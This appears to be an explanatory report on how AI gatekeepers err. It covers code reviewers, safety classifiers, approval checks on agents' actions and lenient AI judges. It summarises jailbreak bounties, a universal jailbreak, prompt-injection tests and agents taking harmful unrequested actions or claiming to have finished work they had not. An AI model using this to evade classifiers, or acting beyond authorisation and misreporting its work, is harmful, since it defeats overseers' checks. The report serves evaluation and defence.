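Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first but did not do so on new code. Verifying each note in a separate step and showing the reviewer which ones were wrong worked better. This recovered 12 points for one model, though the gain for a second was smaller and not statistically significant.

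Yang and colleagues also found cases in which AI reviewers accepted a misleading description of a change as accurate. A project could withhold descriptions from its reviewer, but Shahriar and colleagues point out that this would often remove the explanation of what the change is supposed to do.

### Passing the tests and being mergeable

A reassuring description of a change doesn't affect whether it passes tests, but tests can let through changes that a maintainer would refuse. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference between test results and maintainers' decisions using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests for judging a proposed fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, of which 265 had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each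 one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had merged years before and accepted only 68% of them, so their judgement is evidently inconsistent. After adjusting for this, METR concluded that roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests would not be merged. If tests were the only gate and the maintainers' verdicts were taken as correct, about half of all approvals would be errors.

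Not all of these errors would harm users. Some fixes failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but others were just badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The AI systems, which dated from 2024 and 2025, also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor normally would.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that many of the SWE-bench Verified tests it had audited did this, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can fail a different solution that works equally well. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked, but that was a small sample from three projects.

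The AI company Cognition built a benchmark to reduce both errors, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Maintainers of well-known projects set the conditions a change must meet before they would merge it. The graders run tests and check whether the change stays within scope and follows the project's style. They also run the AI's own tests on the old, broken code, where a useful test should fail. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote warning messages that appeared correctly on the screen, but it sent only the first line of each through the new function the maintainer had requested. A later change to that function could have split the messages, so the solution failed the maintainer's criteria.

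Each task's developers test their own grading before anyone uses it. They submit deliberately wrong solutions as planted test cases to see whether any pass, and a valid but unusual solution to see whether it fails.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter conditions. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The share of mergeable solutions is at least as high as the score, because a solution that breaks an essential condition scores zero, while one that meets them all can still lose points for quality.

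In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because closer review often found cases the original programmers had missed. During one audit, an AI agent found a security flaw in code that a project had already accepted, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

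## How often do safety classifiers pass harmful requests?

To block harmful requests, developers use safety classifiers, which are models that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it replies. If a classifier lets a chatbot explain how to make a nerve agent, nobody except the person who asked may ever find out, whereas a bug that a code reviewer misses eventually makes the program misbehave. Developers can measure quite precisely how often a classifier blocks harmless requests, but they have only test results for how often it passes harmful ones, and these vary enormously with the test.

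### How the screening works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its chatbot, Claude, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier scores the user's request. A second scores the reply after each token (a word or part of a word) that Claude writes, and the system cuts the reply off if the score passes a threshold. As with a spam filter, raising the threshold makes the classifier more lenient.

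Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic retrained for this one job. Their training is based on a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what Claude may and may not discuss. For example, according to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Another language model wrote the training examples, a large number of harmless and harmful exchanges, to fit these rules.

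To set the thresholds, the researchers first capped the rate of false refusals. For example, the system could refuse at most 5% of single questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most test attacks within those limits, without fixing the number of misses in advance.

### Why the two errors come from different data

Hardly anyone who uses a chatbot asks about nerve agents, and this low base rate makes it easy to put an upper bound on false refusals without reading any requests. If a classifier stops 0.05% of ordinary requests, it wrongly stops at most 0.05% of them, or 500 in a million.

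If a classifier blocks 500 of a million requests, the 999,500 that get through might include no harmful ones, or ten, or a hundred. Someone who read 3,000 of them at random would probably find no harmful requests, even if there were a hundred. Developers therefore measure misses on requests they already know to be harmful, either by generating attacks with software or by paying people to attack the system. The resulting false-accept rate applies to that set of attacks and doesn't carry over to real use, where some attackers are less skilled than the hired ones, others are more patient, and a method that works may spread.

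### The first version

Anthropic began with a strict prototype and invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works on nearly every question in a field. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of testing, no submitted method produced answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product.

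One apparent success against the classifier was caused by a fault in the surrounding software. The classifier correctly flagged the reply, but the system went on sending up to 128 more tokens. A test of the classifier alone would have recorded a correct denial.

Anthropic tested the improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, on 10,000 machine-written attacks. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against Claude without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues note that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

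After the tests with machine-written attacks, Anthropic let people try to break the safeguards themselves. For a week in February 2025, members of the public tried to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack in that it told participants immediately whether an answer counted as harmful. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have updated them.

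Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a weapon takes many steps to make. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak they aren't independent, since the method that works on one step will probably work on the next. By this reasoning, a classifier that misses 4% of attacks at random is much safer than one that misses 4% because a single method always works, even though both have the same false-accept rate.

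### The newer version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four classifier designs that Anthropic paid people to attack. A "serious hole" in the table is an attack that extracted answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as complete as an unguarded model's. The table gives computation relative to the oldest design.

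| Design | Serious holes found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores requests and replies separately | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| Scores each reply together with its request | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for flagged cases | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe first, larger classifier for flagged cases | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

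The newest design uses a probe, a simple formula that turns the numbers Claude computes internally while writing into a danger score. Because Claude computes those numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

One hole in 198,000 attempts is a count of methods for getting past the classifier, not of harmful answers, so it can't be read as a false-accept rate. The testers sent many messages while working out a method, and someone who has found a hole can use it repeatedly. The count also excludes answers that helped an attacker with only one or two questions.

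The newest design's lead is also less certain than it appears in the table. If it had as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the oldest, testers would still have found at most one about 12% of the time. Finding a second would have put it roughly level with the two middle designs. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the design with a small first classifier, but experts outside the programme later found some with automated tools and a lot of effort.

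A harmful answer that gets past a classifier may be a poor one. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. They expect attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

The paper contrasts the new false refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but this sevenfold drop overstates the improvement because the 2025 system had different rules and its rate counted conversations rather than single requests. The like-for-like gain is modest, since the oldest design in the table had a rate of 0.073%. Both designs in the middle had lower rates than the newest one.

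The newest design's large gain is in computing. Anthropic puts the extra computing it needs at about 1%, compared with nearly 24% for the 2025 version. Most of this saving comes from letting most traffic skip the second stage. When Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic in December 2025, the probe cleared about 94.5% of it without any further check. The second stage then released more than 99% of the exchanges it received. As with the two passes in Claude Code, the second stage can correct the first one's false alarms but not its misses.

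The probe's miss rate therefore matters most. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe used alone, with its threshold set to flag only 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In the two-stage system, the probe flags 5.5% of traffic, so it should miss fewer attacks.

OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first one sorts by topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determines whether a message is about biology and sends only those that are to a more compute-intensive check. Harmless biology questions therefore get the second check too, and a message skips it only if the first classifier judged it to be about something else.

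### Stopping harmless requests on purpose

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model whose skill at finding security flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. Its classifiers cover both cybersecurity and weapons. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. A request is dual use if the same help would serve an attacker or a defender.

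Anthropic deliberately sets the classifier to stop some requests from the two safer groups. It calls this band of harmless requests the "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, the safety report published with that model in September, Anthropic again chose a wider margin because the model was more capable. Fable 5.1's safeguards stopped fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but still intervened more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

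Another model may still answer a blocked request. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current model, says that most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. This makes a wrongful denial less harmful, which is a reason for a stricter threshold under the formula for Meta's advertisers.

The safeguards mainly hinder people who work in the fields they cover. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which the safeguards interfered. Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The combined pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about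 15% of the tasks. Rates like these don't show up in averages over all traffic, because most traffic has nothing to do with science or security.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company began sending about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. That figure alone doesn't show whether the classifier became more accurate or only more lenient.

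Misses in cybersecurity are harder to measure. In the June system card, quoted by SC Media, Anthropic judged that breaking these safeguards was "extremely difficult", though not impossible. Someone did break them, and the jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a false-accept rate of under 1% for one known technique, measured after Anthropic could prepare for it. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which is weaker than evidence that none exists.

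### Classifiers that approve an agent's actions

AI agents can delete files or publish data, so some companies use a classifier to approve their actions in place of the user. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses such a classifier, has more published error rates than most. Those published rates vary so much that giving a single miss rate would be misleading.

| Test of auto mode | Actions it should stop | Missed |
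|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not stated | 7% |
| Invented maintenance tasks with vague instructions | 142 | 81% |

The data-leak result and the 17% figure come from the same March 2026 evaluation. The blog gu-log (2026) reports that the quick first pass alone missed 1.8% of the leaks, so adding the second pass tripled the misses here too. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% is more reliable than either miss rate because it is based on 10,000 real actions, about 40 of which auto mode wrongly blocked.

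In the test with planted commands, the human testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Asking the user to confirm everything the classifier approves would therefore have caught few of them. Anthropic also found that the testers stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

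Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public or private. On new attacks that Anthropic never saw, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's post gives no new false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether the classifier became better at distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones or merely stricter.

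BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study in which researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four kinds of maintenance work, such as cleaning up old files or restarting a service, in 128 variations. They varied how specific the instructions were, how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. An AI judge, with some human checking, labelled the resulting 253 actions. Claude Code's auto mode passed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones.

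The classifier was responsible for only some of those misses. Auto mode lets some kinds of action through by rule, and only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier. The study's miss rate for the dangerous actions among those 160 was 70.3%, which works out to 64 that the classifier approved. Auto mode let the other 51 dangerous actions through by rule, so a better classifier would not have caught them.

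BestHub points out that the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tests used different material. The invented tasks concentrated on borderline cases, where it is hard to say what the user had authorised. A programmer who tells an agent to "clean up" a shared system may meet many more of these cases than one who gives exact instructions.

Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs that also covered OpenAI's equivalent, the Auto-review mode of its programming assistant, Codex. The attacks hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a web page. The test had 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

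| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the action check | With the action check |
|---|---|---|
| Newest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is impressive for Claude but is almost no evidence about auto mode, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it, leaving on average less than one in 720 for the check to stop. The Codex figures are more informative about a gatekeeper. With Auto-review on, successful attacks fell from about 137 to 42, so roughly 31% of the attacks that would have worked still did. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and it notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. The test also left out the protections built into both companies' own browser tools.

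Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, an AI model found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The figures leave out every session that the safety system did not flag, so they are not miss rates. The rates for the two modes may also differ because people who choose auto mode give their agents different work.

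### Letting verified professionals through

A wide safety margin blocks many people with good reasons to ask, such as a security team testing its own network. Anthropic's verification programmes let such people apply for looser safeguards while everyone else keeps the standard ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program. Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on some of Anthropic's ordinary models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

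Whether approving a request is an error of leniency can depend on who sent it. If a hospital's security team asks for help testing an attack on its own systems, approval may be correct, but approving the same request from a stranger would be a mistake. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases from the text alone, so part of the decision moves to whoever checks applications for looser safeguards. If that person wrongly admits a criminal group, every dangerous request that the looser safeguards then pass is an error of leniency, and no test of the classifier will reveal it.

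Later monitoring could catch some of these errors. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable conversations for 30 days to monitor them for safety. It is also preparing a system that will automatically monitor data in the customer's own storage. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 under an agreement that Anthropic retains none of their data, so it cannot re-examine their conversations if it later learns of a new jailbreak. The product page describes these rules for Fable but not how Anthropic monitors verified users of Mythos.

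The page also does not report an error rate for admissions, how many organisations have applied, how many Anthropic has turned away, or how often it has withdrawn access.

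## Do AI judges lean towards approval, and does a second reviewer help?

Developers often use one language model to check another's work. The checking model, called an AI judge, may decide whether an answer is correct, whether an AI agent has finished its task or whether a scientific paper is sound. A judge is a gatekeeper if its verdict determines whether the work is accepted. Many judges pass bad work much more often than they reject good work. But some make the opposite error more often, and the best judges of 2026 make both errors at similar rates on ordinary cases.

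### Judging feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus* (October 2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues measured AI judges' lean towards approval using 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, counting it as invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that the student had not written.

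Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback, so their wrongful-denial rate was below 4% and their false-accept rate was above 75%. The researchers call this pattern agreeableness bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a judge could miss most of it and still have high accuracy, as at the invented permit office.

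Combining the judges helped a little. A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because an item that only a few judges rejected still passed. A minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid, caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. All 14 judges accepted about a quarter of the invalid items, so no voting rule could have caught those.

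The researchers mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid without having experts label all of it. The worst estimate by a single judge was too strict by 17.6 percentage points. The judge rated 75.2% of one model's feedback as valid, while the experts rated 92.8% as valid. The majority vote was off by up to 4.8 points and the veto by up to 2.8, after the researchers repaired many missing or garbled verdicts.

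A regression came closer. It estimates each judge's two error rates and each model's true share of valid feedback by finding the values that best fit how often each judge approved each model's feedback, while staying close to the experts' labels where those exist. Without any expert labels, its estimates were off by up to 15.8 points. With labels for five models, its estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average.

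The remaining 1.2 points is an error in an estimated average. A developer can use the regression to estimate how much of a model's feedback is bad, but not to identify which pieces, so it would not prevent any false approvals.

### Do newer judges do better?

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on computers and phones. People checked every record and found that the agent had failed in 57% of them. The table shows six of the judges. The hard cases are 284 records, mostly ones that the human checkers at first disagreed on.

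| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Failures caught, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o, from 2024, missed 31% of the failures, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed 11%. Across all 27 judges, false passes outnumbered wrongful rejections by three to one, but Opus 4.8 was nearly balanced and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards rejection. Much of the improvement depends on easy cases. On the hard cases, even Opus 4.8 passed 30% of the failures, and it was right 69.7% of the time, about as often as if it had called every record a failure.

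AI judges do well when they are given the correct answer. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) gave ten recent models 600 difficult questions, each with the correct answer and a chatbot's answer to grade. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. With brief instructions, 81% of their few mistakes were false passes. The accuracy figure may be too high, because the researchers took a verdict as the truth whenever at least 90% of the verdicts on an answer agreed, so a mistake that nearly all the judges shared counted as correct.

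Whether a judge leans towards approval also depends on the model. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots' answers respect human rights, judges built on Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while the judge built on ChatGPT did the opposite.

AI reviewers can be lenient with scientific papers, which have no answer key. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that AI reviewers built on older models gave passing scores to as many as 82% of the fabricated papers in one group, often after raising concerns about their integrity. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) also found that AI reviewers missed errors and gave inflated scores. The scores still carry some information. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from three companies all rated papers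 that a conference had accepted above those it had rejected, though Gemini gave some rejected papers fairly high scores.

### What causes the lean?

A judge may pass bad work because it cannot see what is wrong. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a judgment error and distinguishes it from a judgment bias, in which something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, changes the verdict. Researchers test for a bias by changing only the irrelevant feature and checking whether the verdict changes. A low catch rate alone doesn't show whether error or bias is the cause.

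One tested cause of leniency is the worked examples that developers often include in a judge's instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied how many of these examples ended in acceptance. When most did, the judge accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset and 83% in another, which was 29.5 and 19.5 points more than people accepted. When most examples ended in rejection, the judge stayed within 1.5 points of the human rate. Skewed examples can cause leniency, but the judge barely leaned when the examples were balanced, so they cannot explain every lenient judge. Jain and colleagues' instructions included one worked example whose first verdict was "valid", which may have made their judges more lenient, but this is a guess.

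Good examples can also make a judge stricter. In *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), where judges checked edits to charts, giving them four examples raised the share of bad edits that Gemini 3 Pro caught from 64.0% to 84.3%. GPT-5.2 improved from 69.6% to 82.5%, while a weaker judge, LLaVA-Critic-R1, stayed at about 32%. The gains could come partly from the judges rejecting more edits of every kind.

Detailed instructions had a similar effect in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment. They made the judges stricter, reducing false passes from 81% to 52% of all mistakes, but barely changed overall accuracy. Letting the models reason for longer changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

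Sun and colleagues tested which evidence the judges used. The judges saw an agent's last few screenshots and the agent's own account of its actions and reasoning. Removing the account changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Changing which screenshots the judges saw altered only 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than running the same judge twice. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges are lenient because they accept an agent's claim that it has finished. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the judges relied heavily on the agent's account, since it didn't test the effect of that claim separately.

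Other explanations are conjecture. Gemini 3.7 Flash was by far the most lenient judge in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, and they suggest that it may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. None of these experiments tests whether chatbots trained to please their users carry that habit into judging, and the name "agreeableness bias" describes the pattern without explaining it.

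### Correcting a biased judge's score

If developers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can work back from its pass rate to the true share of correct items. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Let *q*1 be the share of correct items that the judge passes and *q*0 the share of incorrect items that it catches, so that its false-accept rate is 1 − *q*0. The items that pass are a mixture of correct ones and missed errors:

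observed pass rate = true accuracy × *q*1 + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − *q*0)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (observed pass rate + *q*0 − 1) / (*q*0 + *q*1 − 1)

A judge like those in the student-program experiment passes 96% of correct answers (*q*1 = 0.96) and rejects 25% of incorrect ones (*q*0 = 0.25). If a chatbot's answers are right 60% of the time, the judge passes 57.6 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones out of every 100, for an observed pass rate of 87.6%. The formula then gives (0.876 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.25 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.126 / 0.21, or 60%, which is the chatbot's true accuracy.

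The correction works perfectly here because the example gives the exact error rates. In practice, developers estimate them from a human-labelled sample, and a small mistake in *q*0 changes the corrected result a lot.

| Value of *q*0 that the developer assumes | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 47.5% |
| 0.25 (the true value) | 60.0% |
| 0.30 | 67.7% |

The formula is sensitive to mistakes in its inputs because it divides by *q*0 + *q*1 − 1, which measures how well the judge tells correct items from incorrect ones. For this judge the number is only 0.21, which multiplies any mistake nearly fivefold. If the judge guessed at random, the number would be zero and its pass rate would contain no information about accuracy. With a judge as good as Claude Opus 4.8 on ordinary cases, overestimating *q*0 by the same five points would turn a true accuracy of 60% into an estimate of about 62%.

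Having people label more items reduces the uncertainty, but slowly if the judge is weak. In the example, Lee and colleagues' method would still give a margin of about 20 points either way with human labels on 100 correct and 100 incorrect items, no matter how many other answers the judge had graded.

The formula also assumes the judge has the same error rates on the new items as on the labelled ones. Opus 4.8 caught 89% of failures in the full set of agent records but 70% of the hard ones, so a developer who measured *q*0 on easy items could badly overestimate it for hard ones.

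An uncorrected pass rate can be too high or too low. In the example, it overstates accuracy when the true figure is below about 95% and understates it above that, because the correct items the judge rejects then outnumber the incorrect ones it passes. The pass rate can therefore be close to the true accuracy when nearly all the work is good, even though the judge passes three quarters of the bad work.

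### Do more AI judges help?

A second judge is useful only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang tested juries made by running one model several times and taking a majority vote. They measured how strongly the errors within a jury were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the jurors always err together. On one set of questions, juries of Qwen3 models scored 0.94 to 0.97 and juries of MiniMax models 0.66 to 0.71.

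A standard statistical formula converts these numbers into a count of independent votes. If *n* votes have correlation *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.04 votes, and five with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3. The jurors in this test mostly had to pick the better of two answers, so the exact values may not apply to a judge that approves or refuses.

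Mixing different models helps, but Yang, Hou and Yang found that even mixed juries did worse than independent voters would have. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

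With the agent records, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the records, but that helps only if someone can tell which judge to believe. A judge that passes everything and another that fails everything would together score 100% on this measure.

Pooling works better when reviewers point out specific, checkable mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to 11 AI review systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. Running the same model three times uncovered nothing new, so the gain came from using different systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

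Pooling the 11 systems' reviews produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. An editor who rejected a paper whenever any system reported a problem would catch nearly every planted error but might never accept a paper. As with the AI code reviewers that only wrote comments, the errors these systems missed are not quite false approvals.

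A second reviewer may help more if it can check something the first cannot. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. One of their twelve systems looked up the cited papers, checked the mathematics with algebra software and ran code to verify numbers. They found that such tools help when they supply something the model lacks. For machine learning, where the models appeared to know the literature better, looking up citations gave the system no clear advantage over the best single model.

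### What happens when a person checks the machine's approvals?

Human reviewers differ more from each other than AI reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, found that the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two people. A person may therefore notice something that a panel of models would miss. But in controlled trials, human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

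People may also check less carefully when a machine has raised no objection, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce a problem, they were more likely to miss the problem than students who had no aid.

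Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues found a similar pattern among trained professionals in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004). Twenty readers examined 60 sets of breast X-rays with software that marked suspicious areas, and 19 others examined the same X-rays without it. The readers with the software found fewer of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. This suggests that an unmarked X-ray reassured the readers. It doesn't show that such software does harm overall, because the two groups took part in separate studies and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cases that the software got wrong.

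Inspectors worried about confirmation bias among officers reviewing visa applications that a tool had rated low-risk. An officer's agreement with the tool is weak evidence that an approval was right, because the rating may have influenced the officer.

Even a reviewer who does not know the machine's verdict may make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the testers were even worse at stopping the dangerous commands that the classifier missed than at stopping those it caught. They were answering ordinary permission prompts, not reviewing the classifier's approvals, so they were unlikely to be deferring to it. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and classifiers.

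## How do adversaries exploit a fast lane?

Developers usually measure a gatekeeper's errors on cases that nobody has tailored to it. Once the gatekeeper is in use, people who want to get past it can study how it sorts cases and tailor their own to qualify for the fast lane.

### The carnival booth

In the late 1990s, US airlines began using Computer Assisted Passenger Screening (CAPS), a program that compared passengers' ticket-buying records with a secret profile of past terrorists. On each flight it flagged the few percent of people who best fitted the profile, plus a small number at random. Staff scanned the flagged passengers' checked bags for explosives and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, also began searching the passengers themselves more closely. Everyone else went through the usual metal detector.

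*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that using a profile to choose which passengers to search made airports less safe than choosing them at random. The profile was secret, but passengers could tell they had been flagged when staff searched their bags. A terrorist group could therefore send members on trips with nothing illegal on them, see who wasn't flagged, and choose an attacker from among those members.

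Suppose staff can search 8% of passengers closely. If they pick them all at random, every passenger faces an 8% chance of a search, whatever they have learned about the system. If staff instead pick 6% by profile and another 2% at random from the rest, someone who knows that the profile doesn't flag them faces a chance of about 2%.

To estimate the effect on security, Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a close search catches an armed passenger 75% of the time and the basic check 25%. Random selection then catches 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29% of attackers. The mixed system catches 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26% of attackers whom the profile never flags. The gap is small because few people get a close search under either system. The detection rates are invented, but as long as close searches catch more than basic ones, profiling does worse than random selection whenever the profile has less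 than a 6% chance of flagging the attacker.

A real group cannot test the system forever, so Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated how many trips it would need. The true risk scores were secret, so they tried several possible distributions of scores for terrorists and other passengers, and simulated 7,000 attacks for each distribution and each number of trips. Profiling became worse than random selection once the attacker had made four trips without a flag, and the score was useless after six. A more accurate profile made little difference, because the simulated group could keep recruiting until it found someone with a low score.

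This result requires that the profile stay the same between the test and the attack, that passengers can tell whether the program flagged them, and that tests require few resources. The second condition was easy to meet. Charles Simonyi, a senior Microsoft engineer with nothing to hide, realized that an airline had singled him out when staff unpacked his bags on trip after trip. Chakrabarti and Strauss also cite reports that the September 11 hijackers had taken the same flights in the weeks before the attacks, although they may have been rehearsing rather than testing the profile.

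Attackers can run far more tests online than a terrorist group could run on airport security by taking flights. Anthropic's paid testers made 198,000 attempts to get past one version of its safety classifiers and found one serious hole.

### What defenders of profiling reply

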